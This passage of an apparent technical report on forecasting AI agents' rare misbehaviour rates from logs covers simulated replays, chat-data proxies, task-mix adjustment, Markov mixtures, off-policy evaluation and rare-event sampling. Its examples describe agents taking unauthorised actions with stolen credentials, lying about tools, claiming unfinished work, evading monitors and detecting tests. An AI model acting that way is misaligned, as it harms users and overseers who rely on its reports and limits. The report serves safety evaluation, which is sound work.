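Replaying an agent's work is harder than replaying a chat, because each step depends on files, servers and earlier commands that may no longer exist. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had a second language model imitate the tools.

They tried this on about 120,000 Codex sessions by OpenAI employees. The imitating model had access to the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses, and read-only versions of network services. To check realism, they gave another model a real and a simulated continuation of the same session and had it pick the real one. It chose wrongly 11.6% of the time when the imitating model had none of these resources, and 49.5% of the time when the imitating model had all of them. Random guessing would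 be wrong 50% of the time.

When GPT-5.4 replayed its own sessions in this way, its rates of misbehaviour were similar to the real ones. This tests how realistic the replays are, but it doesn't test the forecast, because neither the model nor the mix of tasks had changed. The paper also forecasts rates for GPT-5.5's internal use, but doesn't report the rates that followed. The sessions all had a full copy of the code available, and these may not be the sessions where agents do the most damage.

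Later models may detect the simulation more easily. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* notes that inconsistencies in simulated tool responses can reveal that the setting is artificial and influence the model. This can make the model look worse as well as better. In one study the post describes, models that often reasoned about how they were being judged respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests.

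Simulation is more reliable for comparing two models, since both can be given the same tasks. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol, according to its system card. But even on the same tasks, a monitor may catch a larger share of one model's failures than the other's. The system card also reports that Astra's misbehaviour is generally harder for monitors to detect, even when they see both its reasoning and its actions, so some of the reduction could come from failures the monitor missed.

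### Testing with public chats

Outside researchers rarely have access to a company's private conversations. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) tried the same method on WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations that volunteers had with older ChatGPT models in 2023 and 2024. Five OpenAI models each wrote a new final response to about 100,000 of these conversations, and graders checked the responses for 19 kinds of misbehaviour.

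The predicted rates had a correlation of 0.65 with the rates in real use, and 95% of them were within a factor of about eleven of the real rates. In Williams and colleagues' comparison of three of the models, predictions were off by an average factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent private conversations. Predictions based on WildChat correctly identified which of two models would misbehave less often in 63.9% of comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing.

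These errors are small given that the conversations were two or three years old, which suggests that many common chat failures do not depend much on the exact mix. But WildChat conversations overlap little with the work agents do. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% were only a greeting.

Sheahan and Carroll identified six categories as most relevant to agents, including lying about tools and claiming to have finished work that the model had not done. They report errors about 37 times larger for these six than for the other categories. This is hard to reconcile with their average error of 3.6 times for all eight misalignment categories, which include these six, unless the two figures are different kinds of average. The actual rates came from ChatGPT, where few conversations involve long tasks with tools, so the errors could be larger for a deployment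 made up mostly of agents.

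## Adjustments when the task is unknown or only partly recorded

Standardising failure rates to a target mix requires knowing each run's task, which the model provider's deployment logs often don't record. A company may also delete users' text for privacy, and one run can combine several kinds of work. Existing labels may be meant for another purpose, such as billing, so "internal tools" could cover both a harmless report and a change to a live server.

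### Bias that a coarse label leaves behind

Suppose each recorded label g covers several hidden kinds of task, and kind s has failure rate p(s). Let w(s) be that kind's share of the label's runs in the log, v(s) its share of the label's runs in the target mix, and t(g) the label's share of the target mix. After standardising by label,

estimate − true rate = Σ_g t(g) Σ_s (w(s) − v(s)) p(s)

where the inner sum covers the kinds of task under label g. The error is zero if the kinds under each label fail equally often, or if their shares within the label stay the same. In the earlier example, work on live customer servers grew from 20% to 50% of system administration. The formula gives 0.5 × (0.2 − 0.5) × (0.042 − 0.002) = −0.006, which is more than half of the true rate of 0.011.

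Adjusting for a coarse label can give a worse estimate than not adjusting. Suppose next month's runs are 80% coding and 20% system administration, but none of them touch live servers. The true rate is 0.8 × 0.0001 + 0.2 × 0.002, or 0.00048. The direct average of the old log is 0.00109, which is 2.3 times too high. Standardising by label gives 0.8 × 0.0001 + 0.2 × 0.01, or 0.0021, which is 4.3 times too high. The new runs include more system administration, which raises the failure rate, but that work is much safer, which lowers it. The direct average ignores both changes, and the resulting errors partly cancel. Standardising by label accounts only for the first change, so the error from ignoring the second is not offset.

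### When only some runs have labels

If labels are missing for reasons unrelated to failure, the analyst can drop the unlabelled runs and lose only precision. But people often add labels after something has gone wrong. Suppose 60% of safe runs have a task label, and an incident team has labelled every failed run. The labelled system administration runs then include all 10 failures but only 594 of the 990 safe runs, so their failure rate is 0.017 instead of 0.01. The coding rate is too high by about the same factor.

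The same imbalance is useful when the analyst creates it deliberately. If the logs still contain the users' requests, the analyst can use them to label the task of all eleven failed runs and a random sample of 500 others. This gives the number of failures on each task and an estimate of each task's share of all runs. With ten system administration failures and a sample in which 10% of runs are system administration, the estimated failure rate is 10/(0.1 × 10,000), or 0.01. Its relative error is about 34%, compared with 31% if all 10,000 runs had labels. Epidemiologists use the same idea in case-control studies, where they examine every patient with a rare disease but only a sample of healthy people.

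A language model can label all the runs instead, but even a fairly accurate one introduces bias. Suppose it labels 95% of coding runs and 90% of system administration runs correctly. The group labelled coding contains 8,550 coding runs and 100 system administration runs, and more than half of its expected failures come from those 100. The group's failure rate is 0.00021, about twice the true coding rate. The group labelled system administration has a rate of 0.0067, which is about a third too low. Averaging the two rates for the half-and-half mix gives 0.0035, but the true rate is 0.00505.

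Each group's rate is a weighted average of the true rates, a for coding and b for system administration, so the analyst can solve for them:

0.000214 = 0.988a + 0.012b
0.0067 = 0.333a + 0.667b

With these expected rates, the solution is almost exactly a = 0.0001 and b = 0.01. With real counts, the estimates can be much worse. If one failed run has the coding label and the other ten have the system administration label, the corrected coding rate is slightly negative. The correction also assumes that labelling errors are unrelated to failure within each task, so the model's input should include only the user's request. A model given the whole run may well label any run with a stolen credential as system administration.

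### Inferring the task from the states

If the requests are gone and only the sequence of states remains, the states still give some information about the task. System administration makes up 10% of the runs in the running example, but runs that reach "access denied" have a 36% chance of being system administration:

0.1 × 0.5/(0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 0.36

For runs that never meet a refusal, the chance is about 6%, and for runs that fail it is 92%.

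A mixture of Markov chains extends this calculation to the whole run. Each run has a hidden type, drawn once at the start, and each type has its own transition table. Miles and Webber (2024), in *Dynamical mixture modeling with fast, automatic determination of Markov chains*, describe the standard way to fit such a mixture, which is an algorithm called expectation-maximisation (EM):

1. Start with a random guess at each run's probability of belonging to each type.
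2. Set each type's share to the average of these probabilities. Build its transition table from weighted counts, so that a run with a 90% chance of belonging to a type adds 0.9 of each of its moves to that type's table.
3. For each run, multiply each type's share by the probability of the run's starting state and of all its moves under that type. Divide by the total over all types to get new probabilities.
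4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the fit stops improving.

EM's result depends on the starting guess, because it can stop at a solution that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall. Miles and Webber's version, variational EM, is fast enough to run from 100 random starts by default. It also chooses the number of types. In one simulated test with 100 runs of 30 moves each, they allowed up to ten types and the algorithm correctly kept four.

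### Too little information in the running example

No algorithm can recover the two tasks from the states used so far. If the time spent in "working" doesn't depend on the task, a run can only end without a refusal, end safely after a refusal, or fail after a refusal. Two numbers then describe the whole log: the share of runs with a refusal (0.14) and the share of refusals that lead to failure (0.0078). A mixture of two tasks has five unknowns: one task's share of runs, and each task's chance of a refusal and chance of failure after one. Infinitely many mixtures therefore fit the log equally well, and so does a single chain that doesn't separate the tasks.

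More detailed states can solve this. Suppose the analyst splits "working" into "editing code" and "running a system command". In coding, 80% of working steps are edits, and in system administration 80% are commands. Suppose a run has four edits and six commands, followed by a refusal and a safe end. The two extra commands multiply the odds of system administration by 4², or 16, and the refusal multiplies them by 5. If the odds started at 1 to 9, they are now 80 to 9, which is about a 90% chance that the run is system administration.

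If every run had ten working steps, a classifier that knew these probabilities and used only the edits and commands would mislabel 0.9% of runs. Even so, the runs it labelled as coding would fail at a rate 36% above the true coding rate, because they would include about 33 system administration runs, each a hundred times as likely to fail as a coding run.

The types that EM finds are unlabelled. They might correspond to tasks, but they might equally correspond to customers or to how long the agent keeps trying. To tie each type to a task, the analyst can label a few hundred runs by hand and set the probabilities for those runs to 0 or 1 in step 3. Without these labels, a forecast that half of next month's runs will be system administration can't be applied to the types.

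### Why rare failures barely separate the types

Miles and Webber prove a limit on how well any method can classify runs, even if it knows the true transition tables. It depends on the Kullback-Leibler divergence D(A,B), which is the average, over runs of type A, of the logarithm of how much more likely the run is under A than under B. For two types with shares μ_A and μ_B,

share misclassified ≥ ½ (e^(−D(A,B)) + e^(−D(B,A)))/(1/μ_A + 1/μ_B)

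With the original states of the running example, D is 0.37 for coding runs and 0.53 for system administration runs, so any classifier will misclassify at least 6% of runs. Events after a refusal contribute only 0.002 to the first figure and 0.02 to the second. A failure is strong evidence about a run's task, but the divergence weights evidence by how often it occurs, and failures occur in about eleven runs out of 10,000.

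The best possible classifier here mislabels 9.9% of runs. It labels failed runs as system administration and all others as coding, because even a run with a refusal is more likely to be coding. An analyst who used these labels to estimate failure rates would get 0% for coding and 100% for system administration. The analyst should therefore keep the probabilities from the mixture rather than assign each run to its most likely type, and should be suspicious of any type that consists mainly of failures.

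Variational EM also handles rare failures poorly because it adds one artificial count to every exit in every type's table. The same smoothing produced artificial failures with a single table, and with two types it produces about twice as many.

### When the types can be recovered

Kausik, Tan and Tewari (2022), in *Learning Mixtures of Markov Chains and MDPs*, give conditions under which a different method recovers every run's type with high probability. It compares runs in pairs, using estimates of what each run does next from each state, and groups the runs that behave alike. The result can then serve as the starting guess for EM. There are two main conditions:

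- Each type settles into a stable long-run pattern, and the runs are long compared with the time this takes.
- For every pair of types, there is a state (or a state and action) that both visit often and that leads to clearly different next steps.

With K types and S states, the method needs roughly K²S runs, each about K^1.5 times as long as the settling time. These estimates omit logarithms and constants that depend on how often the types visit the distinguishing state and how much they differ there. In a simulated grid world with two types, the method classified 96.6% of runs correctly, compared with 73.2% for EM from a random start.

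Both conditions are a poor match for agent logs. An agent's run ends, so in the long run it stays in a final state, and the share of time it spends in "access denied" falls to zero. The second condition also depends on the difference between the probabilities, not their ratio. The chances of failure after a refusal, 0.001 and 0.02, differ twentyfold but are less than two percentage points apart. Tasks are much easier to distinguish by common steps, such as editing code, than by the rare step the analyst cares about.

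Spaeh, Sotiropoulos and Tsourakakis (2023), in *ULTRA-MC*, likewise assume in their theory that every state can be reached from every other. They note that EM is useful in the right setting but isn't guaranteed to recover the true types. Their method fits each chain to the average time taken to get from one state to another, which lets it handle over 1,000 states, compared with about 100 for earlier methods.

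Sequences from real data can be hard to tell apart even when they are long. Miles and Webber tried to separate listening-history segments from the ten most active users of the music service Last.fm, with 100 genres as the states. Variational EM misclassified 45% of segments of length 100 and 30% of those of length 250. For segments of up to length 100, they report twice the accuracy of the best method in an earlier study of the same data. Their theory suggests that doubling a segment's length should roughly square the error rate, for example from 10% to 1%, but the error rate fell much more slowly here, mainly because four of the users had similar tastes. Two agent tasks that involve nearly the same commands could be equally hard to tell apart.

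### Hidden causes in off-policy evaluation

Reinforcement learning researchers have studied hidden causes in off-policy evaluation, which estimates the results of one policy (a rule for choosing actions) from data collected under another. For agents, this might mean estimating how often a new version will fail using only the old version's logs.

A hidden confounder is an unrecorded variable that affects both the action and what happens next. The task is one in the earlier example, where agents ask for approval mostly in system administration. A naive estimate would lead us to expect more failures from a new version that asks more often. This bias disappears if the hidden variable affects only the choice of action or only what follows.

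*Model-Free and Model-Based Policy Evaluation when Causality is Uncertain* (Bruns-Smith, 2022) distinguishes two kinds of hidden confounder. Some are drawn independently at each step, as economists often assume of unexpected changes in the oil price. Others persist, such as a patient's socio-economic status, which is unlikely to change between hospital visits. An agent's task persists, since it is normally fixed for the whole run.

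The recorded states still satisfy the Markov assumption if a confounder is redrawn at each step, but not if the confounder is a task that stays fixed throughout the run, because past states then give information about the task. Suppose that in the running example, a run could continue after a refusal and meet a second one at the same rates. After one refusal, the run has a 36% chance of being system administration, and its average chance of failing is 0.0078. After a second refusal, these chances rise to 74% and 0.015. Adding the number of refusals to the state would capture some of this effect, but only as an indirect sign of the task.

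### Confounders redrawn at each step

Bennett, Kallus and colleagues (2020), in *Off-policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning with Latent Confounders*, developed a method for confounders that are redrawn at each step. The method estimates how much more or less often the new policy would visit each state, then weights the logged rewards to minimise the worst-case error. The result is an estimate of the long-run average reward in a process that never ends. The method needs a separate model that gives the probability of each value of the confounder from the recorded state, action and next state, but the paper doesn't cover how to fit it.

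The first experiment used a process with three states, two actions and two values of the confounder, in runs of 100 steps. The second used a 10 × 10 grid and runs of 200 steps. In the main comparisons, the method received the true probabilities for the confounder. In the three-state process, its bias was close to zero with enough runs. The competing methods converged on wrong answers there, even though they received confounder values drawn from the same probabilities. The method also had smaller errors than the competing methods on the grid.

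Bennett and colleagues then made the confounder at each step depend partly on the one before. The error grew only slightly when this dependence was weak and kept growing as the dependence became stronger. A task that never changes during a run makes the dependence about as strong as possible. The method would better suit confounders that are closer to independent at each step, such as brief, random server outages. Joining runs end to end would create the endless process the method requires, but the task would still stay the same within each run.

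### Confounders fixed for a run

Yu, Peng and colleagues (2024) allow for persistent confounders in *Two-way Deconfounder for Off-policy Evaluation in Causal Reinforcement Learning*. They assume that every hidden confounder is either fixed for one run or shared by all runs at the same time step. In medical data, the first kind might be a patient's educational background and the second a public holiday. With N runs of T steps, this leaves N + T sets of hidden values to estimate instead of N × T.

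A neural network learns one list of numbers for each run and another for each time step. It fits these numbers by predicting both the action and what happens next, since a confounder influences both. The method then uses each logged run's estimated numbers to simulate the new policy many times, and averages the results.

Yu and colleagues compared the method with eight others. It often had the smallest error in a simulated process with 50 steps and between 250 and 2,000 runs, and it did throughout in a simulation of tumour growth. Removing either the numbers for runs or those for time steps made the errors much larger. Yu and colleagues then broke the assumption by adding confounders specific to both a run and a time step. The method was fairly robust to this in the first simulation, but in the tumour simulation it beat the others only when the assumption held exactly.

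The evidence from real data is weaker. On the records of 3,707 intensive care patients, the model that accounts for hidden confounders had an average prediction error of 0.251, compared with 0.252 for an ordinary model that ignores them. The standard errors are about 0.006, so the difference is not evidence of an improvement. Yu and colleagues also evaluated policies on these records, but nobody knows those policies' true results.

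This method fits agent logs better than Bennett and colleagues' method because it uses a value fixed for each run, which is the right form for a hidden task. The values shared by time step fit less well, because the seventh steps of two runs usually have nothing in common. A server outage would affect all runs in progress at the time, whichever step each had reached.

The method also keeps each logged run's hidden values when it simulates a new policy, so it estimates how a new version of the agent would perform on the old task mix. That estimate doesn't apply when the agent stays the same and the task mix changes. Reweighting the runs for the new mix would require matching their hidden values to actual tasks. The method's error bound is also too loose to help much with rare failures. One term in the bound is a constant divided by the square root of the number of runs. For 10,000 runs, that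 term is 0.01 times the constant, while the failure rate is about 0.001.

### A range when the target mix is uncertain

When the analyst knows each task's failure rate but not next month's mix of tasks, they can calculate the overall rate for a range of plausible mixes. If system administration could make up anywhere from 5% to 50% of runs, the overall rate lies between 0.0006 and 0.005. This range may be enough for a decision. A company that accepts a failure rate of at most 0.002 can go ahead as long as system administration stays below about 19% of runs, and it can monitor that share far more easily than the failure rate.

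The range does not include uncertainty in the two task rates. Suppose there was one failure in 9,000 coding runs and ten in 1,000 system administration runs. Combining the ends of the 95% intervals for these rates with the two extreme task mixes widens the range to 0.0002 to 0.009. This is deliberately cautious because it assumes the worst case for both rates and the mix at the same time.

### Sensitivity bounds without task rates

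When the task rates are unknown too, the analyst can still limit how much hidden differences could matter and calculate the range that follows. This is called sensitivity analysis. One simple version needs no task labels. Suppose no kind of run, recorded or not, becomes more than Γ times as common in the target mix or falls below 1/Γ of its old share, and each kind keeps its own failure rate. The overall rate can then rise or fall by at most a factor of Γ:

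0.00109/Γ ≤ target rate ≤ 0.00109 × Γ

With Γ = 5, the rate lies between 0.0002 and 0.0055. The half-and-half mix, which makes system administration exactly five times as common, has a true rate of 0.00505, close to the upper end. No value of Γ is large enough for the bound to cover new tasks.

Information about the states can narrow the range. Suppose a trial of next month's work shows that 30% of runs meet a refusal. The analyst then only has to limit how much the average danger of a refusal could change from 0.0078. If it could change by at most a factor of three, the failure rate is between 0.0008 and 0.007, so the upper end is nine times the lower end instead of 25 times. This range contains the true rate only if the danger changes by no more than a factor of three. Here it changes by a factor of 2.2.

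### Published bounds for changes in the agent

In off-policy evaluation, Γ instead limits how much the hidden variable changes the odds of each action. *Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (Kallus and Zhou, 2020) uses Γ to find the lowest and highest values of a new policy that are compatible with the data. If Γ is 1, there is no hidden confounding. In the earlier example, agents asked for approval in 80% of system administration runs, 5% of coding runs, and 12.5% of runs overall. The odds for system administration are 4, which is 28 times the overall odds of 1/7, so Γ would have to be at least 28.

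Kallus and Zhou write that their assumptions allow a confounder to be either fixed for each individual or redrawn at each step, whereas Bruns-Smith describes their method as relying on independent draws. Kallus and Zhou's formal condition is that switching policies changes the long-run frequency of each state by the same factor for every value of the confounder. A fixed task could easily break this condition. If a new version of the agent were denied access half as often in system administration but just as often in coding, the factor for the "access denied" state would be 0.5 for system administration and 1 for coding.

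Bruns-Smith compares two ways to calculate a lower bound on a new policy's value when the hidden confounder is redrawn at each step. The model-free method estimates future rewards directly from the recorded states and actions. The model-based method searches for the worst transition table compatible with the data. It can include a second limit, Δ, on how much the confounder changes the odds of each next state. An analyst might set a low Δ for a step that works the same way in every task.

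The experiments used four small test problems in which the new policy was better than the old one, and measured how much confounding each method could allow while still guaranteeing this. The model-free method lost the guarantee at Γ = 6 in one problem and at a value below 3 in each of the other three. The model-based method kept it in two problems for every combination tested, with Γ and Δ up to 10, and in a third for every Γ tested when Δ was 2.

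Much of this advantage comes from the extra assumption about transitions. Part of the advantage remains even with an extremely large Δ, because the model-based method requires the action probabilities in each state to add up to one and the model-free method doesn't. Bruns-Smith does not claim that estimates from a transition model are more efficient in general.

Bruns-Smith also compared the model-based bounds with those from an earlier method by Namkoong and colleagues, which allows the confounder to persist, in a setting where hidden confounding affected only the first action. In the table, higher values are better, and a tighter lower bound is closer to the value in the first column.

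| Test problem | Value with no hidden confounding | Lower bound if the confounder is redrawn | Lower bound if it may persist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toy problem, 3 states | 0.52 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| Graph, 8 states | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.03 |
| Discrete MC, 22 states | −15.7 | −16.0 | −64.5 |
| Grid world, 16 states | −0.36 | −0.41 | −2.39 |

The gap between the two methods is exaggerated because they define the strength of confounding differently. When Bruns-Smith gave both the same value of Γ, the earlier method's bounds improved in the first two problems but remained unusable in the other two. The tighter bounds assume that the confounder is redrawn at each step, so they don't apply to an agent's task, which stays fixed. The bounds that allow for a fixed task are so loose, even with one confounded step, that they could hardly help with a failure rate near one in a thousand. If the requests are still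 in the log, reading the eleven failed runs and a few hundred others will usually narrow the range far more.

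## Adding new runs where the logs are thin

Adjusting the estimate can't make up for a log with too few failures. If the estimate for the target mix is still too uncertain, the analyst has to run the agent again. A well-chosen batch of new runs can reduce the uncertainty as much as a batch ten times its size drawn in the old mix, and starting runs partway through a task can save far more computation.

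### Which tasks to run

Suppose the target is the half-and-half mix and the budget is 10,000 new runs. Ignoring the old log for a moment, the variance of the standardised estimate is smallest when the number of runs of each task is proportional to

t(g) × √(p(g)(1 − p(g)))

The number of new runs for each task should be proportional to the task's target share times the standard deviation of a single run's outcome, counted as 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. This product is 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005 for coding and 0.5 × 0.0995 ≈ 0.05 for system administration, so about 91% of the new runs should be system administration.

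| How the analyst splits 10,000 runs | Coding | System administration | Relative error for the half-and-half mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in the old log | 9,000 | 1,000 | 31% |
| As in the target mix | 5,000 | 5,000 | 14% |
| By target share times standard deviation | 913 | 9,087 | 11% |

The old log already has more coding runs than this split requires, so an analyst who keeps the log should use all 10,000 new runs for system administration. The relative error then falls from 31% to about 9%. Matching that error with new runs in the old mix would take about 99,000 runs.

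The agent fails at system administration tasks a hundred times as often as at coding tasks, but system administration needs only ten times as many runs because the standard deviation grows with the square root of the failure rate. Uesato and colleagues prove the same square-root rule for choosing among starting conditions. If the cost per run differs between tasks, each task's number of runs should also be divided by the square root of its cost per run.

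The rule requires the same failure rates that the analyst is trying to estimate. Using the log's raw rates is risky, because a task with no recorded failures seems to have a standard deviation of zero and would get no new runs. Adding half a failure and half a success to each task's counts, as the Jeffreys prior does, avoids this. For system administration, with 20 runs and no failures, the estimated rate becomes 0.5/21, or 2.4%, and the task gets most of the budget. A task with no runs in the log needs a pilot batch first.

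This split is poor for estimating the failure rate on coding tasks, since 913 coding runs would probably contain no failures. This has little effect on the overall estimate because coding accounts for only about 1% of the failures in the half-and-half mix. A team that planned to deploy the agent only for coding would need a different split.

### Restarting runs from intermediate states

Most complete runs never come near a failure. Multilevel splitting, a standard method for simulating rare events, saves the runs that get partway to one and continues each several times from that point.

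An earlier example had an agent that failed only after four moves in a row, each with probability 0.1. Add a fifth move at the start, meeting a refusal, also with probability 0.1. The failure rate is now 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. Each move is a level. The analyst starts 1,000 runs from the beginning and counts how many meet a refusal, then starts 1,000 from saved refusals and counts how many begin looking for credentials, and so on. The estimate is the product of the five proportions, and its relative error is

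√((1 + 0.9/(0.1 × 1,000))⁵ − 1) ≈ 21%

That takes 5,000 partial runs. A direct average would need about 2.2 million complete ones.

*Unbiased simulation of rare events in continuous time* (2021) describes a version in which every run that reaches a level splits into a fixed number of copies. Suppose 1,000 runs start, each run that reaches one of the first four levels splits into ten, and 104 copies end in failure. The estimate is 104/(1,000 × 10⁴), or 1.04 in 100,000. A variant called fixed effort keeps the number of runs at each level constant by drawing their starting points from the runs that reached that level. If no run from one level reaches the next, the estimate is zero. With only 30 starts per level, this would happen in about one attempt in five.

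For a given number of levels, the variance is smallest when every level is equally hard to reach from the one before, according to *Large deviations principle for the Adaptive Multilevel Splitting Algorithm* (2015). A single very unlikely move between levels makes the estimate unreliable. If four of the five moves had probability 0.5 and the last had probability 0.00016, the failure rate would still be one in 100,000, but 1,000 starts per level would give a relative error of about 250%.

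In the running example, only one coding refusal in 1,000 leads to failure. Estimating that chance to within a relative error of 30% takes about 11,000 restarts from coding refusals, compared with 111,000 complete runs, and the restarted runs are shorter. To reduce the number of runs much more than tenfold, the analyst would need to find another level between the refusal and the failure, such as "credential found".

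An adaptive version sets the levels as it goes, by repeatedly stopping the runs that have made the least progress and replacing them with copies that branch off from more advanced ones. Bréhier, Lelièvre and Rousset (2014), in *Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms in an idealized case*, prove that the estimate is unbiased however many runs the algorithm replaces each time, provided that it can draw the replacements exactly. *Fluctuation Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* (2014) reports that, with many runs, the adaptive version is also as precise as one with optimally placed fixed levels.

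Splitting needs a measure of progress towards failure, because knowing only whether an unauthorised action happened gives no way to rank the runs that haven't failed. The ideal measure is the chance of eventual failure from each point, which Yang and colleagues consider infeasible to compute for tokens. A rough version is good enough, though, so the analyst can rank states by the chance of failure, u, estimated from a transition model. If the ranking is poor, splitting becomes less precise but stays unbiased. In chemistry, Moracchini, Pigeon and colleagues (2026) describe the same dependence on the progress measure and the number of copies in *Girsanov Reweighting for Uncertainty Propagation in Rare-Event Kinetics*. They get a standard error by repeating the whole procedure independently and measuring the spread of the results. Agent evaluators should do the same, because failures that descend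 from the same early run are not independent evidence.

### Drawing restart states in their natural proportions

States with the same label can have different chances of leading to failure. Suppose that one coding refusal in ten happens where another user's key is within reach, and that the agent fails after 1% of those refusals and never after the others. The average failure rate is 0.001, as in the running example. An analyst who restarts equally often from both kinds of refusal, perhaps to cover the interesting cases, would get 0.005, which is five times too high. Restarting only from refusals with a key within reach would give 0.01.

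The restart states therefore have to appear as often as they do in ordinary runs of the same task, which can be done by drawing at random from that task's logged refusals. Drawing from all refusals together would bring back the bias from pooling tasks, so it is simplest to estimate the chance of failing after a refusal separately for each task.

Differences between states also make splitting less precise, even when the states appear in the right proportions. Lagnoux and Lezaud (2016), in *Multilevel branching splitting algorithm for estimating rare event probabilities*, analyse the case where the chance of reaching the next level depends on where in the current level a run starts. In the five-move example, about 100 runs survive each level and each is restarted ten times. If half the survivors had a 20% chance of going further and the other half had none, the relative error would rise from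 21% to about 29%. More restarts from the same 100 states would help only a little, so the analyst would need more distinct states.

### What a restart has to restore

A state label such as "access denied" is enough to choose a restart point, but the restart must restore everything that could affect what happens next. In the invented log from the first section, the agent used an administrator's key that it found in another user's folder. If the restored server lacks that folder, the run can't fail that way, so the estimated rate is too low.

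At a minimum, a valid restart restores:

- the files, running programs and permissions on every machine the agent can reach
- the tools, with the same behaviour and the same open sessions
- the agent's memory, meaning the full text of the run so far and any notes it has saved
- the original task and whatever remains of its step or time limit

The random choices after the restart must be new, or every copy will repeat the logged run. Outside services are the hardest part, because nobody can roll back a website or a sent email. A simulated replacement for these services, like the one used to replay Codex sessions, adds its own errors. Restarts also bring the agent close to a harmful act thousands of times, so they need an isolated copy of the environment.

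A simple check is to restart a few hundred logged runs at ordinary points and compare the rates of common outcomes, such as the agent asking for help or giving up, with those in the original log. Failures are too rare for this comparison. If the rates differ, the restored states are missing something.

Some evaluators write the intermediate states by hand instead of saving them from real runs. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) re-examines a test of this kind by Phuong and colleagues, who studied whether early Gemini models could do tasks relevant to spreading copies of themselves. In one task with four milestones, two models each made ten attempts at every milestone, starting from a prepared state, and failed them all. From each model's 40 partial runs, Phuong and colleagues derived an upper limit on the chance of completing the whole task of less than one in 2,700. With the same kind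 of prior, 40 failed attempts at the whole task would give a looser limit of about one in 12.

The lower limit holds only if the prepared states resemble those that the agent reaches on its own. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* notes that they may not, and cites a finding by Højmark and colleagues that milestone-based estimates can understate how often an agent succeeds from start to finish. This could happen, for example, if an agent finds a route around a milestone. For a rare failure, that would mean an unauthorised action that doesn't follow a refusal, and restarts from refusals would never reveal it.

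Existing benchmarks that restart agents midway may not report the needed probabilities either. Many measure whether repeated tests agree on the best next action. In *Same Winners, Different Success Rates*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) prove that two actions with success rates of 90% and 80% produce exactly the same pattern of winners as two with 20% and 10%. The results also look perfectly stable when every attempt fails, because the actions tie at zero. Xu, Yang and colleagues recommend also reporting the success rate, which requires no new data.

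### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws runs from a distribution in which failures are more common, then weights each failure to undo the change. If q(x) is the chance of drawing run x and p(x) is its chance in ordinary use, the estimate from n runs is

p̂ = (1/n) Σ Yᵢ × p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

where Yᵢ is 1 for a failure. Suppose an altered version of the agent takes an unauthorised action after 10% of coding refusals, instead of 0.1%. About 100 of 1,000 restarts from a refusal then fail. If the alteration makes every way of failing a hundred times as likely, each failure counts as 0.01, so the estimate is 100 × 0.01/1,000, or 0.001. Its relative error is about 9%, compared with 100% for 1,000 restarts of the original agent.

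The analyst can change either the starting conditions or the agent's choices. In 2018, Uesato and colleagues changed the starting conditions for a simulated racing car and a simulated human body that had to stay standing. They trained a program to predict the risk of failure from each start, using data from earlier, less skilled versions of each agent. They then sampled starts in proportion to the square root of the predicted risk. A start with a hundred times the predicted risk was therefore ten times as likely to be chosen, and a failure from it counted a tenth as much in the estimate.

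Estimating the car's failure rate to within a factor of three 95% of the time took 750 runs instead of 11,000. For the body, it took 15,000 instead of 510,000, or 34 times fewer. Finding one failure took about 3,100 times fewer runs for a typical version of the body. Estimation gains less because it has to cover all the ways of failing, while a search can stop at the first failure.

Only the relative sizes of the predictions matter, so the estimate is unaffected if they are all ten times too high. But if the predictor wrongly rates some starts as safe, those starts are rarely run, and the estimate will usually be too low. Uesato and colleagues suggest also running a direct average and using it if it finds several failures, which at worst doubles the number of runs. Their approach would suit agents with a long history, because a company could train a predictor on older versions' failures and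 use it to choose which requests to run.

### Changing the agent's choices

*A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* (Corso, Kim and colleagues, 2022) shows how to weight runs from an altered agent. The weight of a run is the original agent's probability for each action divided by the altered agent's, multiplied over all the actions in the run. The environment's probabilities, such as the chance that a server refuses a command, cancel out, but the analyst still needs both agents' probabilities for every action, which for a language model means every token.

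Long runs make these products unstable. Suppose the ratio at each token typically differs from 1 by about 10%, independently of the others. After 50 tokens, the effective sample size is still about 61% of the number of runs. After 1,000 tokens, it is about 1/21,000 of the number of runs, so 100,000 runs would have an effective sample size of about five. Agents often write far more than 1,000 tokens in a run. Restarting shortly before the dangerous moment and using the altered version only for the next command would keep the product short.

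An altered agent can also fail often but in the wrong ways. Yang and colleagues split the squared relative error into two parts:

relative error² = (1/n) × ((1 − r)/r + D/r)

Here r is the altered agent's failure rate, and D measures how unevenly the alteration raised the probabilities of the different ways of failing. D is zero if the alteration multiplied all of these probabilities by the same factor.

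Suppose the original agent fails after 0.1% of refusals, half the time by using a stolen key and half the time by rewriting the permissions. The altered agent uses a stolen key after 9.99% of refusals and rewrites the permissions after 0.01%. In 1,000 restarts it fails about 100 times. In 90% of such batches, every failure involves a key, and the estimate is about half the true rate. The failures in these batches all have the same weight, so the usual checks don't reveal the error. In the other batches, a single rewritten permission typically raises the estimate to more than five times the true rate. The estimator is unbiased, but its relative error is about 160%, worse than the 100% from restarting the original agent.

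Mixing in some runs of the original agent limits how large the weights can get. If half the runs come from each version and each weight divides by the average of the two probabilities, no weight can exceed two. Corso and colleagues call this defensive importance sampling.

### Results for language models

The published results for language models cover short, single responses rather than long runs with tools. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* used altered versions of five models to estimate how often each model would give a harmful answer to each of 313 harmful requests. The estimates matched those from brute-force sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough for probabilities around one in 10,000. However, the brute-force estimates used 10,000 responses per request, so for probabilities that low, each was based on about one harmful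 answer and had a relative error of around 100%.

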